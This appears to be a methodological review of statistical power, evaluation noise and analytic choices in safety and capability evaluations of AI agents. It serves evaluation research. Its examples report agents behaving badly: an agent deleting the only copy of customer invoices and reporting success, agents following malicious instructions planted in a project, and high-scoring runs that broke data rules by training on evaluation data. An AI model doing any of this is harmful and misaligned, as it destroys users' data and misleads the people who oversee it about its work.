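# Statistical Power and Analytic Flexibility in Evaluations of AI Agent Trajectories

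## What an agent trajectory is and what is inferred from it

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. This software, called the scaffold, provides the tools and a loop in which the model picks an action, receives the result and picks again. Before companies and governments rely on an agent, evaluators give it tasks in a closed test environment and record what it does. A trajectory, which many evaluators call a transcript or log, is the record of one attempt at one task. Evaluators use a collection of trajectories to draw conclusions about the agent, including whether it is safe enough to use.

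Such conclusions are often less certain than the published percentages make them appear. Long tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators may have few trajectories to count. This limits statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real difference. Evaluators can also select, label and count the same trajectories in many defensible ways. This freedom, called analytic flexibility, means two careful teams can reach different answers from identical data.

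### One task from instruction to score

In an invented example, an agent works in a copy of a small company's build server and is instructed to free at least 20 gigabytes on a full disk and get the nightly build passing again. The scaffold adds a general prompt, a command line, a file editor and a 30-minute limit. The model first writes that it will look for large folders and issues a command to list them. The output shows a 14-gigabyte cache, some small log files and a 31-gigabyte folder named "archive". The model deletes the cache, which the build can recreate, but this doesn't free enough space. It then deletes the archive without opening a text file inside it that warns that the folder holds the only copy of the customer invoices. It restarts the build, which passes, and reports success.

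An automatic test then checks the free space and the build, and the run passes. A judge, which is a second language model, reads the trajectory and, using a written rubric, labels it as a case where the agent destroyed data without permission. The same trajectory therefore counts as a success in a table of capabilities and a failure in a table of safety results.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, contains 241 tasks in which a note or a configuration file makes an ordinary request unsafe to carry out directly. Across 13 models, agents caused harm in 82.5% of the runs on those tasks, excluding runs in which the agent was incapable.

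For simple scaffolds the record has an exact form. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the trajectory of a run with K steps as

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where C₁ is the opening prompt, G_k is what the model generates at step k (reasoning, text, tool calls), R_k is what the environment returns, and ⊕ joins the pieces end to end. The formula assumes that the conversation only ever grows. In longer runs the scaffold may replace old messages with a summary, and an agent may hand work to sub-agents, so that the trajectory becomes a tree of sessions, as *TrajectoryDB* (2026) describes.

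A usable log holds more than the conversation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the scaffold's settings and stopping rules. The outputs include the final submission and the grader's rubric and decision, because graders also make mistakes. It also matters whether the agent chose to stop or hit a step limit, a timeout or a cost cap.

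Even a complete log can lack evidence of harm. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a malicious software package that secretly sends out passwords. The trajectory may contain only the installation command and a message that it succeeded, while the evidence is in the records of the server that received the passwords.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose an evaluator has a few hundred such trajectories and defines failure as destroying data without permission. The failure rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent does this. The evaluator might make three different claims based on that rate.

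"Agent A fails less often than agent B" is a comparison, which helps a buyer choose between products or a developer check a new version against the old one. "Agent A fails in fewer than 1% of runs" sets an upper limit on one agent's failure rate and requires no second agent. "Agent A fails because it does not read warnings" is an explanation, which a failure rate alone cannot provide. The British government's AI Security Institute makes this point in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, using 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and a pass rate does not distinguish those refusals from failures of skill.

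A weaker explanation describes how runs failed, while a stronger one claims what would have prevented the failures. Hu and colleagues sorted harmful runs by cause and attributed 47.7% to a misunderstood task and 25.4% to following malicious instructions planted in the project. This describes the failures but does not establish that clearer instructions would have prevented them, and Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. In the disk-space task, a judge might find that the agent never opened the warning in eight of ten destructive runs, but the agent could delete just as readily after reading it. To find out, the evaluator would have to move the warning into the instruction, run the task again many times and compare the two failure rates.

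### Error, confidence and power

Suppose agent A would destroy data in 20% of all tasks of this kind. An evaluator draws 50 tasks at random and runs A once on each. The expected count is 10 failures, but one draw may give 7 (14%) and another 13 (26%). The difference between the observed rate and the true 20% is *sampling error*.

The *standard error* is the typical size of that gap. For a rate p measured on n independent runs it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 percentage points. An evaluator who observes 10 failures in 50 can go about two standard errors to either side and report a 95% *confidence interval* of 9% to 31%. The 95% describes the method: if many evaluators repeated the study and each built an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. (The approximation is poor when failures are very rare.)

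A comparison can produce two kinds of error. Suppose B's true rate is also 20%, but by luck A fails in 6 of its 50 runs and B in 15. A standard test would indicate that B is worse, which is a *false positive*. At the usual threshold, false positives occur in about one in twenty comparisons between equal agents. Suppose instead that B is safer, with a true rate of 10%, but A happens to fail in 8 runs and B in 7. The test would not detect the difference, which is a *false negative*. The same terms describe a judge's mistakes on single trajectories, such as flagging a harmless run.

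*Statistical power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. With 50 runs per agent and true rates of 20% and 10%, power is only about 29%, so the evaluator would usually miss this twofold difference in safety. Raising power to 80% would take roughly 200 runs per agent.

The amount of data an evaluator needs depends on the claim, and a test large enough to put a useful upper limit on a model's rate of harmful output can still be too small to rank two models reliably. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests for testing chat models. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, and the requests are treated as independent, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful output on such requests is below 0.57%. But if two models have true rates of 1% and 0.5%, a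 comparison on the same benchmark has only 22.6% power to detect the difference.

### What counts as one observation

These calculations all assume that observations are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the error in another. Trajectories violate this assumption in several ways, each of which makes the data seem to contain more information than they do.

Steps within a run depend on each other because the model reads everything it has done so far before each new step. If the agent decides early that the archive is junk, it may issue twelve delete commands, and a judge that labels each command will count twelve failures even though the agent made one misjudgement. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs token by token and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the text, after which small differences grew into different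 strategies. Kaur applies the same reasoning to human testers and counts a hundred probes as one trial if an expert adjusts each one in light of the last reply.

Repeated runs of one task share that task's difficulty. If a folder looks very much like rubbish, nearly every run will delete it; if another has an obvious label, none will. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two sources of variation. For n tasks with T runs each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

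σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² measures how much tasks differ from each other and σ_w² how much runs of one task differ. Further repeats shrink only the second term. Twenty tasks run a thousand times each are still twenty tasks.

Kaur gives an equivalent correction in terms of the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information:

n_eff = N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

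Here N is the total number of runs, m the number per task, and ρ the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values of ρ between 0.304 and 0.774 for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. With ρ at 0.5, ten runs on each of 20 tasks give 200 trajectories but an effective sample of about 36. An evaluator who uses 200 as the sample size gets a standard error less than half the correct size.

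This correction applies when the tasks represent a wider class of tasks, as they must if the claim is about how an agent will behave in use. If the claim covers only those 20 tasks, the first term drops out and every repeat counts as a full observation. Evaluators therefore need to state the unit of analysis, but published reports are not always clear about it. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. The report gives the share of prompts with at least one bad response, but readers cannot calculate from it the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

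Runs launched in the same batch can also resemble each other. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) names shared infrastructure and near-deterministic decoding as likely reasons. For example, a slow server can cause many runs to time out at once.

### One choice, three failure rates

In some runs, the agent is still compressing the archive when the 30-minute limit expires, and it has deleted nothing it should not have. An evaluator can count such a run as safe because no harm occurred, or as missing because nobody knows what the agent would have done next. A cautious evaluator might count it as unsafe, on the view that an agent should get credit only for finishing safely.

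Suppose two agents each attempt 50 tasks. Agent A destroys data in 5 runs, times out harmlessly in 15 and finishes safely in 30. Agent B destroys data in 6, times out harmlessly in 2 and finishes safely in 42.

| Timed-out runs count as | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 10% (5 of 50) | 12% (6 of 50) |
| missing | 14% (5 of 35) | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| unsafe | 40% (20 of 50) | 16% (8 of 50) |

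A looks slightly safer under the first rule and much worse under the third. The gaps under the first two rules are well within sampling error for 50 runs, so an evaluator who chose either would find no significant difference, but one who chose the third would get a "significant" result.

No rule for scoring unfinished runs is obviously right. Counting them as safe rewards an agent for being slow or inept. Dropping them means each agent is scored only on the tasks it could finish, which may be the easy ones and may differ between agents. Counting them as unsafe records harm that did not happen. Recent safety benchmarks use different rules. Hu and colleagues exclude from the denominator any run in which the agent was incapable of the task. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) puts incomplete runs in a separate category. Feng and colleagues rerun any attempt that exceeds the time limit. They count a run that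 ends harmlessly but incomplete as safe if the agent has shown that it can do a harmless version of the task.

The choice can affect a lot of data. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that timeouts made up more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

A similar choice changes the result of a published comparison. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested phone-operating agents at 684 moments where the next tap could do harm. AutoGLM, a small model, took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. But AutoGLM did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases, against 27.6% for Gemini. When the models did take a relevant action, AutoGLM chose the safe one 66.7% of the time and Gemini 85.7%. That gap is far too large to be sampling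 error, and it appears only if the evaluator doesn't count inaction as evidence of safety.

### Long tasks and automated judges

Both difficulties get worse as tasks get longer. Bjarnason and colleagues could collect 60,000 trajectories of software repair because each used an average of only 430,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run in which an agent trying to produce a machine-learning paper generated almost 13 million tokens and started 79 sub-agents. Evaluators can repeat such long runs only a few times, which is a problem because chance has a large effect on the results. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran each of their agent configurations five times per task. In 42% of the configurations, some runs finished and others did not.

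Nobody can read thousands of such records in full, so evaluators use judge models to label them. They must then decide which model to use, what its rubric says and whether it labels single commands or whole runs. Pilditch and colleagues warn that choices that each seem defensible can together produce findings that others cannot reproduce. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices that yields one result. Three judge models, four rubric wordings, two units of labelling and three rules for timeouts make 72 specifications.

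Evidence from research on labelling social-science texts suggests that prompt wording alone can greatly change a language model's judgements. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), one model classed 37.1% of a set of texts as opposing abortion under one prompt and 53.9% under another. The figure in the reference labels was 67.5%. A judge has far more to interpret in a trajectory than in those short texts, where it had a single question to answer.

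Evaluators have proposed four remedies. Bjarnason and colleagues call for more independent runs of each task, with the number set by a power calculation. Supporters of multiverse analysis would analyze the data under every defensible specification and publish all the results together. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read trajectories systematically, including existing ones. Others would fit one statistical model to all the runs, with separate terms for agents, tasks and repeated attempts.

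## The case for more independent runs

Supporters of more runs argue that many published differences between agents are no larger than the difference between two tests of the same agent. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, checked this using 171 results from nine papers on methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, notes or scaffold while leaving the model unchanged. In the median result, the new method beat its strongest competitor by 3.4 percentage points. None of the results had an error bar, and only six averaged over more than one run of the method.

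Zeng and colleagues then ran seven of these methods again, 1,030 times in all, and tested the resulting agents on more than two million trajectories. They compared 341 pairs of setups that shared a model and a benchmark. In 217 of the pairs, the gap between the long-run averages was smaller than one standard deviation of the gap between two single runs. On Terminal-Bench, comparing one run per method identified the best of four methods 33% of the time, against 25% for a random guess.

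### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation for agents that repair software, using the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified. Each of its 500 tasks asks an agent to resolve a reported problem in a real project, and automated tests check the repair. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into twelve configurations and ran each on the whole benchmark ten times, producing the 60,000 trajectories.

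The gap between a configuration's best and worst pass through the benchmark ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, solved 23.9% of tasks on average, but single passes scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. A developer who tested this agent once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a 5-point improvement.

Models choose each token partly at random, and the temperature controls how much. Setting it to 0, so that the model always picks the likeliest token, does not remove all the noise, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change which token is likeliest. At temperature 0, the same agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. For DeepSWE-preview with a scaffold called nano-agent, two runs at temperature 0 typically first differed at the 56th token, compared with the 5th at a higher temperature.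 In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs on a bug in the web framework Django, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, after which one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second looked through the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Changing the temperature also changes the agent under test. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a statistical reason to leave the temperature unchanged. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature 0, it answers a question correctly if that chance was above one half and incorrectly otherwise. This removes the randomness within each question but triples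 the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

Repeated runs also reveal how consistent an agent is. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs of a task, the chance that k runs drawn from those m include at least one success is

1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

and the chance that all k succeed is

C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging these over tasks gives pass@k and pass^k. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. So it solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and luck decides the rest.

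For safety, how failures are spread across tasks can matter more than the average failure rate. An agent that destroys data in 10% of runs might do so every time on a tenth of its tasks, or one time in ten on every task. If users request each task ten times, the consistent agent destroys data at least once on 10% of the tasks, and the erratic one on about 65%. Both agents have the same expected failure rate when each task is run only once.

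### How many runs a comparison needs

An evaluator who knows how much scores vary between runs, or full passes through the benchmark, can use a power calculation to find the number of runs needed. Suppose two agents each make n runs, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of s across runs. Each agent's average score then has variance s²/n, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2s²/n and standard error s√(2/n).

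A test at the usual 5% threshold detects a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap d were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short about half the time. For 80% power, d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This gives

d ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

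and solving for n gives the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use:

n ≥ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² s²/d²

where z_α/2 is the 1.96 and z_β the 0.84. Their sum squared is about 7.85. The median standard deviation across the twelve configurations was 1.5 points, so a 2-point gain requires 2 × 7.85 × 1.5²/2² = 8.8, or 9 runs per agent. A 1-point gain requires 35.3, or 36 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number. With one run per agent, which is still common practice, the power to detect a 2-point gain is about 16%.

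The calculation assumes that runs are independent, that scores are roughly normal and that both agents have the same known s. Normality looks like a reasonable approximation, since 11 of the 12 configurations passed a standard test for it, although ten runs are few for such a test. The value of s is less certain, because ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points are compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7. At the upper end, detecting a 2-point gain would require about 30 runs instead of 9.

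*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes a more precise way to estimate s from the same data. The evaluator computes the variance between runs separately for each task, averages these variances, and divides by the number of tasks. This works because each task's result is a separate random draw. In Wang's example, a model answers 100 questions by coin flip in each of five runs, and the usual estimate has about 500 times the variance of this one.

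Noisier benchmarks need more runs. Zeng and colleagues applied the same formula to methods for improving agents, where s is larger because each run of a method also produces a different agent. A researcher would need about 5 runs of each method to detect the median published margin of 3.4 points on SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, and 23 on Terminal-Bench. A quarter of the published margins were below 1.2 points, and detecting a 1.2-point gap on Terminal-Bench would require 181 runs of each method.

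### The same tasks or new ones

Nine runs can show which agent is better on those 500 tasks, but a company choosing an agent usually cares about its own tasks. Wang argues that error bars based only on repeated runs suit a fixed list of questions, such as a published driving test, but not a measure of general ability. Wang therefore calls the published confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench incorrect.

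The figures for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym show how much such error bars omit. The agent solved 34.4% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

1. An attempt either succeeds or fails. If an evaluator draws a new task and tries it once, the result has variance 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.2257. Part of this comes from the choice of task and part from the randomness of the attempt.
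2. Full runs of the same 500 tasks differ only because of the randomness of the attempts. Their variance is 0.015² = 0.000225, and multiplying by 500 gives 0.1125 for a single attempt.
3. The choice of task accounts for the rest, 0.2257 − 0.1125 = 0.1132.
4. With K runs of all 500 tasks, the formula of Mustahsan and colleagues gives a standard error for new tasks of √((0.1132 + 0.1125/K)/500).

One run per task gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and ten runs give 1.6. The nine additional runs require 4,500 more trajectories and reduce the error by about a quarter. More runs cannot bring it below √(0.1132/500), or 1.5 points. To reach a standard error of 1.0 point with ten runs per task, the benchmark would need about 1,250 tasks.

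This derivation assumes that the attempts are independent, that 1.5 points is the true standard deviation, and that the 500 tasks are independent random draws from the kind of work the claim is about. The last assumption is doubtful because several tasks may come from one software project, and an agent that understands the project will tend to do well on all of them.

Miller's clustered standard error corrects for such groups. For n scores with average s̄, the ordinary standard error is

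SE = √( Σ(s_i − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

and the clustered version adds a term for every pair of different scores within the same group c:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_i,c − s̄)(s_j,c − s̄) )

When scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products of their deviations from the mean are mostly positive and increase the clustered standard error, whereas the products roughly cancel if the scores are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

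Some newer benchmarks report uncertainty from both the variation between trials and the choice of tasks. *DeltaScience* (2026) runs each configuration five times on each of its 65 scientific tasks and uses the variance between trials to estimate the first. To estimate the second, it recomputes the scores on 5,000 random samples of 65 tasks, drawn from the original 65 with repeats allowed. By this task-based measure, 45 of the 55 pairs of configurations differ reliably.

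### Comparing two agents on new tasks

The choice of tasks does less damage to a comparison than to a single score, provided that both agents attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between the agents on each task and taking the standard error of those differences:

SE_paired = √( Var(s_A − s_B)/n )

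Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B)

The covariance is positive when the two agents find the same tasks hard, which makes the paired error smaller. The number of tasks needed is then

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect, and ω² is the variance across tasks in the true gap between the agents' success rates. σ_A² and σ_B² are each agent's variance between attempts at the same task, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per task. In an example with ω² = 1/9 and no variation between attempts, Miller finds that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points requires 969 questions. Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but that correlation gives 1/12, which requires about 727 questions. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 727 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has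 fewer than 100.

Solving the same formula for δ gives the smallest difference that a benchmark can detect with 80% power. The table below shows this difference for two agents that resemble DeepSWE-preview, each tested on 500 tasks. The row for near-identical agents uses a ratio from Wang, who compared two training variants of one model on SWE-Bench-Verified and found that the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much standard error as the randomness of the attempts. The row for dissimilar agents assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two agents' per-task success rates.

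| What the claim covers | 1 run per task | 10 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 500 tasks only | 5.9 points | 1.9 points | 0 |
| New tasks, near-identical agents | 6.0 points | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |
| New tasks, dissimilar agents | 6.5 points | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |
| New tasks, each agent tested on a different 500 | 8.4 points | 6.3 points | 6.0 points |

More runs are worthwhile for a developer who wants to know whether a small change improved an agent. They help much less when the developer is choosing between dissimilar agents, where no number of runs on these 500 tasks could reliably detect a 2-point difference. Testing the agents on different tasks loses most of the benefit of repeated runs.

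### Hundreds of runs on one task

Many teams care about one job of their own rather than an average over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this case with a single machine-learning task. The agent must improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw.

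One study combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the task's data rules, the agents' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while a typical agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs. The study calculated that with only three runs per agent, the weaker of two agents on the same model would have the higher average score 28% to 44% of the time.

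They estimated the number of runs needed with 16s²/d², which is the formula above with 2 × 7.85 rounded up to 16. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the score by 0.0091, and detecting an upgrade of that size requires about 21 runs of each model. Telling apart two agents that share a model but use different scaffolds requires 39 runs of each agent on GLM-5.3 and 113 on GLM-5.3 Flash. The scaffold figures use the widest gap between scaffolds on each model, chosen after the results were in, so most pairs would need more runs.

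The order of the scaffolds also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3 Flash, OpenCode had the highest average and pi the lowest, but with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash the order reversed. The upgrade to GLM-5.3 added 0.0152 with pi and only 0.0055 with OpenCode. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed this pattern after seeing the data and treat it as something to test again. If it holds, a ranking of scaffolds measured on one model may be wrong for another, even if many runs support it.

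Their study also shows that a precise result may not hold on new data. When they scored the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained, and the larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027. Detecting an advantage that small would take about 82 runs of each agent instead of 21.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

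Too few runs can hide a real difference, and they also inflate the differences that reach significance. In the earlier example, agents A and B destroy data on 20% and 10% of tasks, with 50 runs each. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the observed gap must be nearly 14 points to count as significant. Because the true gap is 10 points, a study of this size can reach significance only by overestimating it. The gap in significant results would average about 18 points.

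*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this inflation the exaggeration ratio, defined as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The table below applies this definition to software repair, with a true gain of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between full runs of the same 500 tasks.

| Runs per agent | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap | Exaggeration ratio |
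|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4.2 points | 5.3 points | 2.6 |
| 3 | 37% | 2.4 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 |
| 9 | 81% | 1.4 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 |

The problem also occurs outside AI. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) shows that the exaggeration ratio depends only on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error. The paper estimates that a randomised trial of median power that reaches significance overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds the same pattern in comparisons of language classifiers, with more exaggeration when test sets are smaller and the models are closer in accuracy.

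A significant result can also point in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin find that this becomes a serious risk when power is below about 10%, whereas exaggeration becomes a problem below 50%. In their example, a survey found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter, but earlier research suggested a true difference of well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

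These calculations depend on a guess about the true effect, such as the 2 points in the table. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman now calls their value rhetorical and would not use them in practice, although the 2014 article recommended them more forcefully. An evaluator can't use the ratio to correct a particular result, because that would require knowing the true gain. But the ratio still gives good reason to expect that a large gain found with one run per agent will shrink when someone repeats the test.

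Choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates gains in much the same way, even without a significance test. Zeng and colleagues examined two methods in which a model repeatedly proposes new instructions for an agent and uses test scores to decide which to keep. By those scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on Terminal-Bench tasks. When they tested every version eight times on the same tasks, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points, which showed that the methods had mostly been selecting lucky runs.

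### What more runs cost

The main objection to more runs is the compute they require. Detecting a 1-point gain on SWE-Bench-Verified takes 36 runs of 500 tasks, or 7.7 billion tokens per agent at 430,000 tokens per attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this is a real burden for academic groups, but argue that decisions based on noise waste more resources in the long run.

The argument for more independent runs is probably right for short tasks. In the flight-delay study, at list prices, a run on GLM-5.3 Flash cost $0.45 with pi and $0.58 with OpenCode, so 113 runs of each would cost about $116. On the larger GLM-5.3, 39 runs each of pi and a third scaffold, Hermes, would cost about $750. A company about to adopt one of these agents can easily afford that. The argument is much weaker for tasks where one attempt takes many hours and millions of tokens.

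Evaluators can also get more from a fixed budget. Pairing costs nothing if both agents attempt the same tasks. For claims about new tasks, it is better to add tasks than to repeat them. If each agent gets B attempts in total, with K on each task, the variance of the difference is

(Kω² + σ_A² + σ_B²)/B

which is smallest when K = 1. For the dissimilar agents in the earlier table, detecting a 2-point gap requires about 5,300 attempts per agent with one attempt per task, but 13,300 with ten. However, somebody has to write 5,300 tasks, and single attempts can't show how consistent an agent is. Rules for stopping early can reduce the number of attempts further.

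A team that only wants a good program doesn't need a ranking. It can run an agent several times and keep the best result. In the flight-delay study, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as upgrading to the larger model did. But the team must check how the agent got its result. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore rejected rule-breaking runs before choosing the best.

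More runs also can't correct a faulty score. Zeng and colleagues traced many of the largest gains reported for agent-improvement methods to quirks in the grading. In the version of SpreadsheetBench released with one method, the grader treated every cell containing a formula as empty. Rewriting the instructions of an agent based on GPT-5.4 nano raised its score from 33.5% to 64.6%, but just adding one sentence telling it to write values instead of formulas raised it to 62.5%. With a corrected grader, the agent scored 58.0% before the rewriting and 64.7% after it. The original gain of 31 points was much larger than the noise, but about 24 of those points came from the grader's error.

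## The case for reporting many defensible analyses

Collecting more runs reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. If a result depends on how the evaluator scores timeouts or which judge labels the trajectories, more runs will not remove that dependence. Supporters of multiverse analysis want readers to see which conclusions depend on which choices.

### Two agents and six answers

In an invented example, agents A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once. A commits a clear violation in 12 runs, does something borderline in 6 and times out in 10. B commits a clear violation in 6 runs, does something borderline in 16 and times out in 2. A run might be borderline if the agent deletes a file without permission but a backup exists. The categories don't overlap, and the remaining runs are safe.

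The evaluator can count borderline cases as failures or not, and can count timeouts as safe, count them as unsafe or exclude them. Together, these choices give six specifications. Each p-value comes from the ordinary test for comparing two proportions and is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agents were equally safe.

| Borderline cases | Timeouts | A fails | B fails | A minus B | p-value |
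|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| counted | safe | 18 of 100 | 22 of 100 | −4.0 points | 0.48 |
| counted | excluded | 18 of 90 | 22 of 98 | −2.4 points | 0.68 |
| counted | unsafe | 28 of 100 | 24 of 100 | +4.0 points | 0.52 |
| not counted | safe | 12 of 100 | 6 of 100 | +6.0 points | 0.14 |
| not counted | excluded | 12 of 90 | 6 of 98 | +7.2 points | 0.09 |
| not counted | unsafe | 22 of 100 | 8 of 100 | +14.0 points | 0.006 |

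From the same 200 trajectories, the company that sells B could accurately report that its agent fails 14 points less often, a significant difference, while the company that sells A could accurately report that A's failure rate is 4 points lower.

Now suppose the evaluator tests the agents on 10,000 tasks and every category keeps the same share. The standard errors shrink to a tenth, and all six differences become highly significant. Four indicate that A is less safe, and two indicate that B is. The extra 19,800 runs remove nearly all the sampling error but do not reduce the disagreement.

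### How choices create false findings

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated thousands of experiments in which two groups did not differ, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom of analysis would still find a significant difference. The rate should have been 5%. It rose to 9.5% when the researcher measured two related outcomes and could report either one or their average, and to 7.7% when the researcher tested 20 people per group and added 10 more per group if the result was not significant. Freedom over whether to adjust for gender raised the rate to 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. A researcher with all four freedoms found a false effect in 60.7% of the simulations.

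The arithmetic is simplest when the tests are independent. The chance that at least one of k tests gives a false positive at the 5% threshold is then

1 − 0.95^k

which is 26% for six tests and 97.5% for 72. Specifications applied to the same trajectories are not independent, because they share most of their data, so the true chance is lower. In the simulation with two outcomes, three independent tests would have given 14.3% instead of 9.5%.

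Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how ordinary such a result can look. According to their analysis, students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard an instrumental track (p = 0.040). The data were real and the calculation was correct, but the researchers had tested 34 students with three songs and reported only 20 students and two songs. They also checked for significance after roughly every ten participants and chose one variable to adjust for, the father's age, from the many they had recorded. The p-value was 0.33 without that adjustment.

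A researcher can have the same problem after running only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish between trying many tests and reporting the best one, which they call fishing, and running a single test whose details depend on the data. They write the second case as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data, T the test and φ the analysis choices. Different data would have led the researcher to a different test, but the p-value is calculated as though the test had been fixed in advance, so it understates the chance of a false positive.

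An honest evaluator can easily end up in this position. Suppose the evaluator reads A's ten timed-out runs, notices that several stopped in the middle of a risky command, and decides to count timeouts as unsafe. The reason is sensible, and the evaluator runs only one test, which gives p = 0.006. But if most of those runs had stopped while the agent was reading files, the same evaluator might have excluded them. The reported p-value is therefore wrong, even though the evaluator did not search for a significant result.

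### From one analysis to all of them

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running the alternative analyses instead of guessing their results. They observed that each combination of choices about exclusion, coding and transformation turns the same raw data into a different data set for analysis, and each data set can give a different result.

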